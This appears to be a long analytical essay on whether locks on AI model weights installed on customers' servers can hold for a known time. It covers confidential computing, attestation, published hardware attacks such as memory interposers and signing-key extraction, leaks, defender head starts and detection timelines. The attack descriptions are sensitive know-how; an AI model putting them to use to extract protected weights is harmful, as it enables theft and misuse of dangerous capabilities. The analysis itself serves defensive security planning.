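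A security flaw that a model finds loses its value to attackers much faster than the model does. The Firefox attacks stop working when users install the update, but the thief can use the same weights to look for the next flaw. Defenders can use AI too, and Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, but not all defenders can act on the results equally fast. A critic of open releases quoted by The Next Web points out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Open models may match the stolen one, so that the theft adds no further harm, long before the hospital's defences catch up.

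Comparable measurements for biological misuse are hard to find, and AISI warns against applying its cybersecurity results to other capabilities. Open-weight models might match a stolen model's biological knowledge in half a year, as they have with hacking, or developers might keep that knowledge out of open releases for a decade. In the second case, a lock that held for three months would avoid very little of the total risk. Biological weapons could also do the most damage, so a supplier whose model gives real help with them has the weakest case for relying on a short delay.

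Fraud is likely to be the opposite. Someone who sends deceptive emails needs a model that writes well enough to fool the recipient, and a more capable one adds little. If freely available models already write well enough, stealing a better one adds almost no harm, so a lock on it prevents almost none. The exception would be an ability that open models lack, such as running a long, complicated deception without supervision.

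### Added harm and total harm

The formula counts only the harm that the theft adds, following the idea of marginal risk. That is a fair way to judge copy protection, but added harm can fall to zero while total harm rises. Suppose a gang uses stolen weights to cause €1 million of damage a month. In month 12, an equally capable open-weight model comes out, and 20 other gangs each begin to cause the same amount of damage with it. Total damage rises to €21 million a month, but the theft no longer adds to it, because the first gang could now download an equally capable model.

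Better defences and the arrival of an open model can both end the added harm, but only better defences stop or reduce the damage to victims. After an open model arrives, the damage continues, and the supplier is no longer responsible for adding to it.

A thief who publishes the weights makes the second outcome happen sooner. If the gang steals the weights in month 3 and keeps them private, the theft adds nine months of damage, or €9 million. If the gang posts them online and the other 20 gangs start using them at once, the theft adds €189 million over the same nine months. Both figures assume that the open model would have appeared in month 12 without the theft, so the leak does not count as catching up.

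## Whether weights can be locked for a known time

How much harm a lock on model weights prevents depends on how many months it holds. A supplier that expects an equally capable open-weight model in seven months would like to know that the lock will hold for at least that long. Companies that protect games have never offered publishers such a minimum, and most of their methods do little to protect weights anyway.

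### Why the methods for games do not carry over

Checksums like those in *Year of the Dragon* can detect the changes a cracker has to make to run a game without a licence. They don't help against the theft of model weights, because a thief can copy and use the weights without changing them.

Code virtualization fails for a different reason. It hides a program's logic, such as the steps of a secret licence check, but the supplier of a language model needs to hide the weights, which are billions of numbers. The logic for running the model is mostly multiplication and addition, and anyone can download free software that does it. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how a server loads the weights once into the memory of a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, and then reads them again on every pass, each of which produces about one word.

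A short calculation shows what hiding them would cost. Suppose the GPU has to read 100 gigabytes of weights for each word. The memory of the chipmaker NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs delivers about 8,000 gigabytes a second, according to VentureBeat, so reading the weights takes

100 GB ÷ 8,000 GB/s = 0.0125 seconds per word,

or 80 words a second. If virtualization made this work fifty times slower, as in the earlier example of a game routine, a 500-word answer would take over five minutes instead of about six seconds.

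The supplier could also keep the weights encrypted in memory and decrypt each one when the model needs it, but doing this in software would be slower still. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured about 10 gigabytes a second when software encrypts the traffic between a processor and one GPU. At that speed each word would take ten seconds, 800 times as long as without encryption, and the 500-word answer would take nearly an hour and a half. Many large models use only some of their weights for each word, which makes them faster with or without encryption but leaves the ratio unchanged. Faster memory raises the ratio unless decryption speeds up as well, and NVIDIA's newer Rubin chips read their memory almost three times as fast as Blackwell.

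CloakLM uses a kind of obfuscation that does suit weights. It leaves the numbers unchanged but shuffles the order of the model's layers and scatters the pieces across the GPU's memory. The serving software has a map for finding the pieces, which someone who copies only the raw memory would lack. The GPU still reads the same numbers, so the model runs at almost full speed. Jain and colleagues describe CloakLM's goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy", which is close to what Denuvo sells. But they do not claim to stop an attacker who controls the server's operating system or can read the map, and a customer who owns the server may well be able to do both.

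### Encrypted models on phones

Phone app developers have been putting models on other people's devices for years. They can encrypt a model's file in storage, but the phone has to decrypt the weights before it can use them. *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones* (2018) found that most of the models in its sample had no protection, and identified no software framework that helped developers encrypt one.

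*Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), by Sun and colleagues, showed how little encryption could help. One app hid its decryption step in an encrypted script that it loaded only while running. The researchers still recovered the weights, because the decrypted model had to be in the app's memory, and they did not consider the attack very advanced. Another app encrypted each of its models, packed them into one file and encrypted that file too, but an attacker can read the memory after the app has removed both layers.

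Ordinary servers have the same weakness. Jain and colleagues describe an earlier attack, Hermes, that reconstructed a model perfectly from the traffic between the processor and the GPU. Another attack, TunnelS, let a machine that took no part in running the model copy the GPU's memory without interrupting the service.

### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap with chip features that keep the processor's memory encrypted and let an outsider check which software is running before sending it a key. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* and Gu, Valdez and colleagues' *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describe the parts of the process, which runs roughly as follows.

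1. The supplier encrypts the weights and sends the customer the file. The key stays with a separate key service.
2. The customer's server starts a confidential virtual machine, a sealed-off computer inside the computer. The processor encrypts its memory with a key that neither the server's operating system nor its hypervisor ever holds.
3. The GPU starts in a confidential mode and agrees on session keys with the virtual machine. From then on they encrypt the data they exchange.
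4. The processor and the GPU each produce a report on the firmware or software they have loaded, with a short number calculated from the code. They sign the reports with keys that trace back to secrets inside the chips. Engineers call this attestation.
5. The key service checks the signatures, if necessary with the help of the chipmakers' own services, and compares the numbers with those of approved software.
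6. If everything matches, the key service sends the key into the protected memory. The software there decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU over the encrypted connection.

If the customer changes the approved software to save a copy of the weights, the number in the report changes and the key service sends nothing. The signature also prevents the trick used in the hypervisor bypass, because a hypervisor does not have the key needed to sign a false answer.

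The method is also fast. The weights cross the encrypted connection once, when the server starts, which would take ten seconds for 100 gigabytes. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, found that well-configured systems lost 1 to 3 percent of their speed when answering requests, while poorly configured ones lost 30 to 40 percent.

This speed depends on leaving the weights unencrypted once they reach the GPU's memory. Gu and colleagues explain that code and data must be readable there for the GPU to work on them. According to Jain and colleagues, the GPU controls access to that memory, but encrypting it would slow every read too much. Asad and Grunseid describe the weights as encrypted in GPU memory too, but they measured only speed and assumed the security, so the other two papers are probably right.

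Reading that memory directly would require opening the package that holds the GPU and its memory chips. Gu and colleagues consider this difficult and likely to ruin the GPU. A government laboratory might accept losing several GPUs to get a valuable model, and NVIDIA does not promise to stop such an attack.

### Attacks by people who own the machine

So far, researchers have had more success attacking the processor, whose memory sits in removable modules. In October 2025 a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. It uses an interposer, a small device that fits between a memory module and its socket and records the encrypted data passing through.

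*TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that current server processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same result, as long as the key stays the same. Someone who records the encrypted data can therefore recognise when a value repeats and, if only a few values are possible, work out which is which. The researchers used this weakness to extract the keys that sign attestation reports.

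With a signing key, an attacker can produce a valid report describing software that the machine isn't running. The key service would then send the decryption key to a machine with no protection. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying the attack also breaks attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, because that attestation relies on the processor's confidential virtual machine. A thief can therefore get the weights without opening the GPU.

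Once somebody has worked out the attack, repeating it takes little money or time. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, puts the price of the interposer at about $1,000. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack, while a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, gives a time of about 15 minutes. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, which would be a serious obstacle for an intruder, but a customer with its own server already has both that control and physical access to the machine.

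Intel and AMD say that physical attacks of this type are outside the scope of their protection. Intel repeats this in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives it as the reason the company plans no countermeasures. NVIDIA's position is less clear. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists stopping interposers on processor memory from leaking data among the company's goals, and excludes only "sophisticated physical attacks". But NVIDIA's system needs a processor from Intel or AMD, and neither company promises to meet that goal.

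The same white paper calls it "unacceptable" for identical messages between the processor and GPU to produce identical encrypted data, and describes how NVIDIA varies the encryption with each message. Processors could similarly vary the encryption of data in memory. According to TEE Anchor, an earlier Intel design for consumer machines resisted this type of attack because its encryption changed with every write. But this requires a hardware change, so Intel and AMD can offer it only in new chips.

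Some attacks don't need an interposer. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. An update can block this method, but it probably cannot change a secret that is part of the chip. Tom's Hardware reports on Fabricked, another attack on AMD's system, which anyone who controls the motherboard's firmware can carry out. AMD's security model covers hostile firmware, so Fabricked defeats a protection that AMD did promise.

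Chip makers sometimes fix flaws they never promised to protect against. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for an attack that was out of scope because it required physical access. Such fixes help with flaws in firmware, which AMD can replace remotely, but not with flaws in how the processor encrypts memory.

### What suppliers offer on customers' machines

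Suppliers of closed models have begun to rely on this technology anyway. Google offers its Gemini models on Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud software that runs in customers' own buildings. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in August that the available models included Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro and that the platform supported confidential computing on both CPUs and GPUs. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* describes a version in which the customer buys and maintains Google-certified hardware, Google installs and manages the software, and the models run inside confidential virtual machines.

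The cloud company Cirrascale offers Gemini on a single server with no outside connection. In *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, Driggers of Cirrascale says that the server holds the full model and belongs to Cirrascale or the customer. The model reportedly disappears when somebody unplugs the server. That would defeat a thief who carries the server away, but not one who attacks it while it is running. Isolation also complicates attestation, which normally involves a key service elsewhere. Somebody has to bring the key service or the key to the site, and the supplier presumably can't withdraw access remotely.

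Other suppliers are following. NVIDIA says that Dell and the AI developer SpaceXAI use its confidential computing to protect model weights on business customers' premises. On 21 October 2026 NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal. 新浪网's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) describes it as a way for leading developers to run models on dedicated servers in other companies' data centres. The developer operates and checks the whole software environment itself. This gives the server's owner fewer ways to interfere through software, but the owner still has physical possession of the machine.

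The confidential computing company OPAQUE has published an open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), for deciding when to release the key that decrypts a model's weights. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes OPAQUE's Imran Siddique on the aim: "WCM protects the model from the customer." The manifest is a signed list of the conditions under which a server may decrypt the weights, and the supplier can withdraw access later if the conditions change. The public demonstration passes all 91 of its tests, but it uses made-up evidence instead of evidence from real chips. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware. OPAQUE acknowledges a limit that applies to both kinds of test. Neither deals with TEE.fail, because a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from the chip or from a thief who has extracted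 the chip's signing key.

The approved software may also have a flaw that lets a user extract the weights. Attestation shows which program is running but does not rule out such flaws, and NVIDIA explicitly excludes them from what its design protects against. Neither NVIDIA's description of the design nor Google's overview says how long a model will stay safe.

### Leaks without a broken lock

The best-known leaks of model weights did not involve an attack on hardware. Meta's Llama leaked in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral appeared online in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access.

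In both cases the developer had given people a usable copy, and one of them, or someone they passed it to, published it. These leaks don't show how strong locks are, just as the unprotected copy of *Rage 2* didn't show how strong Denuvo was. Meta sent researchers copies of Llama with no lock, so Llama should not be counted as a lock that held for a week.

Confidential computing might have prevented the Mistral leak. The customer's employee would have had only an encrypted file, and someone who leaks a model out of enthusiasm is unlikely to fit an interposer to the company's server. So a lock can be useful against careless or impulsive people even if a determined owner can defeat it. It offers less protection against the supplier's own staff, some of whom must handle the unencrypted weights or control the key service.

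No theft of a closed model from a confidential computing system seems to have become public. Researchers carried out the known attacks, and they had reason to publish them. According to Unmitigated Risk, *HyperTheft*, from 2024, extracted model weights by studying patterns in encrypted memory. But a thief who stole weights this way would have reason to keep quiet, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that no thefts have happened.

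### Whether anyone can give a figure

The weights are safe only until the first part of the protection fails. If T_c is the time until someone breaks the encryption of the stored file, T_h the time until someone defeats the hardware, T_s the time until someone exploits a flaw in the approved software, and T_p the time until somebody with access leaks the weights or the key, then

L = min(T_c, T_h, T_s, T_p).

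Only T_c can be calculated with any confidence. If the supplier uses a 256-bit key and a thief with the encrypted file can try 10^18 keys a second, finding the right key would take about 2 × 10^51 years on average. Hashmi and Brooke proposed this kind of estimate for travelling programs. It works for a stolen disk, but a customer with a running server doesn't need to guess the key.

The published record on T_h is hard to use. NVIDIA's first GPUs with confidential computing shipped in 2023, and TEE.fail defeated their attestation in October 2025, so the lock arguably held for about two years. A supplier that installs a model on the same hardware now does not get another two years. Each new game with Denuvo gives a cracker at least some new work, but every model on a given type of server relies on the same chips, so TEE.fail is a class break that also affects models installed after it.

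If servers were tested as safes are, and the testers could use the published attack and equipment, they might rate a current server at only around 15 minutes, the same as a TL-15 safe. They would still have to get the key service to accept their forged report, which might take longer if the supplier accepts only particular machines. But a customer working in its own server room will have that time, because no guard will interrupt it.

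A long record without thefts would also prove less than it seems to. Imagine that suppliers had run 100 protected servers for a year each and none had lost its weights. If thefts occur independently at a rate of r per server per year, the chance of seeing none is

e^(−100r),

which is still 5 percent when r is 0.03. The record could therefore not rule out an annual risk of 3 percent for each server. At that rate, a supplier with 20 customers would have about a 30 percent chance of losing its weights within seven months, because one theft is enough. Even this is optimistic, since it assumes that suppliers notice every theft and that one successful attack does not make the next one easier.

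Nobody can currently state a protection time for weights on a customer's machine, at least not one measured in months. A supplier can say that its lock should stop an employee who copies files or an administrator who tries to read the server's memory with ordinary tools. But it has no basis for assuming that the lock will delay a customer willing to tamper with current hardware at all.

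## What can be done with the time a lock buys

A lock that keeps model weights safe for three months prevents harm only if something useful happens in those three months. People who protect buildings have long had a rule that a security system must be likely to detect an attacker, and must then delay the attacker long enough for somebody to respond (Purvis 2013, *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed*, summarising a formula in Garcia 2007, *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*).

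*Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual* (Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor, 2007) applies the rule to a saboteur who must get through a fence, an outer door, a wall and an inner door before destroying a pump. Suppose these five steps take 1, 2, 4, 3 and 2 minutes (invented times), and the guards need 6 minutes to arrive after an alarm. If the alarm sounds when the saboteur starts on the outer door, 11 minutes of work remain and the guards arrive in time. If it sounds only when the saboteur starts on the inner door, 5 minutes remain and the guards arrive a minute late. The last moment at which an alarm still helps is called the critical detection point, and here it comes three minutes into breaking through the wall. A stronger fence without a sensor would not help, because the guards would not set out until the alarm sounded. The manual therefore calls delay before detection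 "of no value".

A delay helps game publishers even if nobody is watching the crackers, because customers buy the game in the meantime. If the defenders of model weights simply wait, the only helpful event is the release of an equally capable open-weight model, which doesn't make the victims of attacks any safer. To protect them, somebody has to repair software, remove the weights from customers' machines, or prepare for particular attacks. If this work starts before a theft, the delay is useful even when nobody detects the thief.

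### Letting defenders go first

A model that is good at hacking can find flaws for software owners as well as attackers, so its developer can give owners access first. Anthropic announced such a scheme in April 2026 in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Its launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview to search their own programs and open-source software for flaws. In June the company added about 150 organisations, including power, water and healthcare providers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI began a limited preview of a model for vetted defenders in May, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

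Finding flaws was quick. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July.

Repairs take longer because somebody has to confirm that a flaw is real, tell the people who maintain the program, write and test a fix, and get users to install it. Anthropic's May update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), put the average time to fix a serious flaw at two weeks. By convention, the finder keeps the details secret for up to 90 days while maintainers work on a fix. At the time of the update, maintainers had fixed 75 of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects, and some had asked the company to slow down. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found the small number of fixes suspicious and complained that Anthropic would not release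 details.

The public record has looked worse since then. By November, Anthropic listed 37,966 findings in open-source software and had marked 217 as fixed, only 15 since September, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Many of the others had not reached a maintainer because Anthropic has too few people to check them, but Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, counts 4,866 that had reached one and were still not fixed. At 15 fixes every two months, clearing those would take more than fifty years. I suspect the list misses many repairs, since Anthropic has said that some projects fix flaws without announcing it. Some reports are also wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, checked 34 reports and found that 19 described no security flaw.

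The list also covers only open-source software. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), it leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products, and companies that fix their own code seem to have done better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 large American participants with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to the Chinese firms, the participants more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they took no longer than before to fix them.

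ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026), however, describes Microsoft as struggling to keep up. Both accounts may be right, because Mosk's data contain only disclosed flaws. They leave out flaws still waiting in a company's backlog, just as a list of cracks leaves out uncracked games.

Mosk also found that the share of the participants' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4 percent. But the number of exploited flaws did not change in a comparison with other large non-Chinese firms, so the share could have fallen because the participants disclosed more flaws. For example, if attackers exploit 14 flaws whether firms disclose 1,000 or 2,500, the share falls from 1.4 percent to below 0.6 percent. The study is good evidence that disclosing more flaws did not help attackers, but weaker evidence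 that it hindered them. It also cannot show whether users installed the fixes.

Software outside the scheme may also have benefited. Independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, had no access to Mythos. Those who had worked only on the participants' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code.

Repairs still help after a theft, because the thief can't use a flaw that has been fixed, and someone with the same model would probably look for many of the same flaws. But the repairs take longer than any lock on a customer's machine can be expected to last. At the launch, Anthropic said that defending the world's systems "might take years", and half a year later Anthropic (2026) wrote that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

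A supplier can lengthen the head start without improving the lock. The Glasswing partners used Mythos over the internet, so none of them needed a copy of the weights. If a supplier offers defenders a new model this way for three months before installing it on any customer's machine, the defenders get a three-month head start that no attack on a customer's server can shorten. Someone could still steal the weights from the supplier, but the supplier controls the building where they are kept.

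### Expiring keys and withdrawn copies

A supplier can also use a lock to limit how long the weights stay on a customer's premises. With confidential computing, the supplier could grant the decryption key for 30 days at a time, and the approved software would have to renew the key or erase the weights. The supplier could cut off a connected server in minutes, although a bank that had built its work around the model might need months to replace the model. On a server with no outside connection, the software has to rely on the server's own clock to determine when the 30 days are over, and the owner may be able to set that clock back.

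Expiry has no effect on weights that have already been stolen because, unlike Hohl's travelling program, they can run on any suitable machine without anyone's cooperation.

Expiry does, however, shorten the time in which a theft can happen. In the earlier example of 20 customers and a 3 percent annual risk per server, withdrawing the weights after three months instead of seven cuts the chance of a theft from about 30 percent to about 14 percent. The benefit disappears if the supplier then puts a better model on the same servers, as most customers would expect, because the risk continues and a thief would get a more valuable model.

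Withdrawing the weights in response to an alarm is harder, because the alarm has to come before the key service accepts a forged report and releases the key. After that, an attacker might copy the decrypted weights within minutes, before anyone could react. An attacker would normally have to switch a server off to fit a device to its memory modules. Switching it off erases the contents of its memory, so the approved software has to ask for the key again after the restart. The supplier could treat any unexpected restart as an alarm and withhold the key until somebody had inspected the machine. Customers would resent the wait after every power cut, and the check would miss attacks that use only software.

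Even after a late alarm, the supplier can protect the remaining copies by suspending the keys of every server with the same chips until it understands the attack.

### Defences against particular attacks

Some defences don't depend on finding individual flaws. Anthropic's May update recommends safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and complete logs, which help even when a fix arrives late. In October the company started a programme that sends engineers to the people who protect power grids, water systems and transport networks. An office can change its login rules in weeks, but replacing old control equipment in a water plant may take years.

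Preparing for biological misuse, by screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment, would probably also take years. Like repaired software, these defences work whether the attacker uses stolen weights, an open-weight model or no AI at all. But a lock that holds for a few months gives governments only enough time to begin, so it matters a great deal whether they have already started when a supplier installs the model.

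A supplier can test its model without safeguards to help defenders choose what to prepare for. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for vetted security teams. The Hacker News reports one test of Claude Opus 5.5 in which the safeguards for ordinary users blocked all 50 hacking tasks. The safeguards for teams with permission to simulate attacks blocked none, and the model completed 34. A thief who ran the weights without filters could probably do about as well, so defenders can learn what a theft would make possible before one happens.

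### Thefts that nobody announces

Denuvo soon learns when its protection has failed, because crackers publish their cracks. A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place and can run the copy in private. The first sign of the theft may be an attack that used the model, and even then investigators may be unable to tell whether the attackers used the stolen model, an open one or neither.

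According to Whitehead and colleagues, an intruder can either rush past the barriers before the guards arrive, or avoid the sensors and take as long as necessary. The second approach suits a customer working in its own server room, because it has plenty of time and no guards to fear. An intruder who is never detected can succeed however strong the barriers are. Whitehead and colleagues also warn against assuming that a system has deterred attackers just because nobody has challenged it. Similarly, a supplier that has never noticed a theft should be careful about concluding that its lock prevented one.

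Silence also makes the lock difficult to improve. Denuvo could see that its updated protection held off a bypass of *Star Wars: Galactic Racer* for about three weeks, and could use that to plan the next update. A supplier whose lock is secretly broken after one month may keep assuming it lasts a year and install it for more customers. It has to learn mostly from researchers who publish their attacks, as with TEE.fail.

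Nobody can recall a cracked game or stolen model weights, but the next game has its own sales window, which better protection can keep intact. Putting a developer's next model behind a better lock doesn't make the stolen one any less dangerous. The theft may even make the next model easier to obtain. If the developer makes it by training the old one further, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, a thief who has the earlier weights lacks only the additional training.

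### A detected and an undetected theft

An invented timeline shows how much an alarm might help. Suppose a supplier installs a model on customers' machines in month 0, and defenders start using it to repair 100 serious flaws in hospital software, ten a month. One customer copies the weights in month 3. If the supplier detects this, it raises the alarm in month 4, withdraws the other copies and warns the defenders, who double their pace. An equally capable open-weight model comes out in month 9.

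| Start of month | Event | Flaws left if nobody detects the theft | Flaws left if the supplier detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Installation, repairs begin | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | Theft | 70 | 70 |
| 4 | Alarm, if the supplier detects the theft | 60 | 60 |
| 5 | | 50 | 40 |
| 6 | | 40 | 20 |
| 7 | | 30 | 0 |
| 8 | | 20 | 0 |
| 9 | Equal open-weight model | 10 | 0 |

One way to measure the danger is to add up the unfixed flaws at the start of each month in which only the thief has the model, from month 3 to month 8. The total is 270 if nobody detects the theft and 190 if the supplier does. It would have been 540 if the thief had copied the weights unnoticed on the first day. The three-month lock therefore halves the danger even if nobody detects the theft, because the defenders were already fixing flaws.

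If they had started only after the alarm and then repaired 20 flaws a month, the total would have been 400. In this example, starting early helps more than having an alarm. The table may also overstate the alarm's benefit. The open-source maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down could hardly have doubled their pace, and if the hospitals' programmers can't either, detecting the theft would only help protect the other copies of the weights.

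The total counts every flaw as equally useful, but an attacker may need only one. If the supplier detects the theft and the defenders double their pace, the thief has none of the 100 flaws left to exploit by month 7. Otherwise, ten remain in month 9, when anyone who downloads the open-weight model can start looking for them too.
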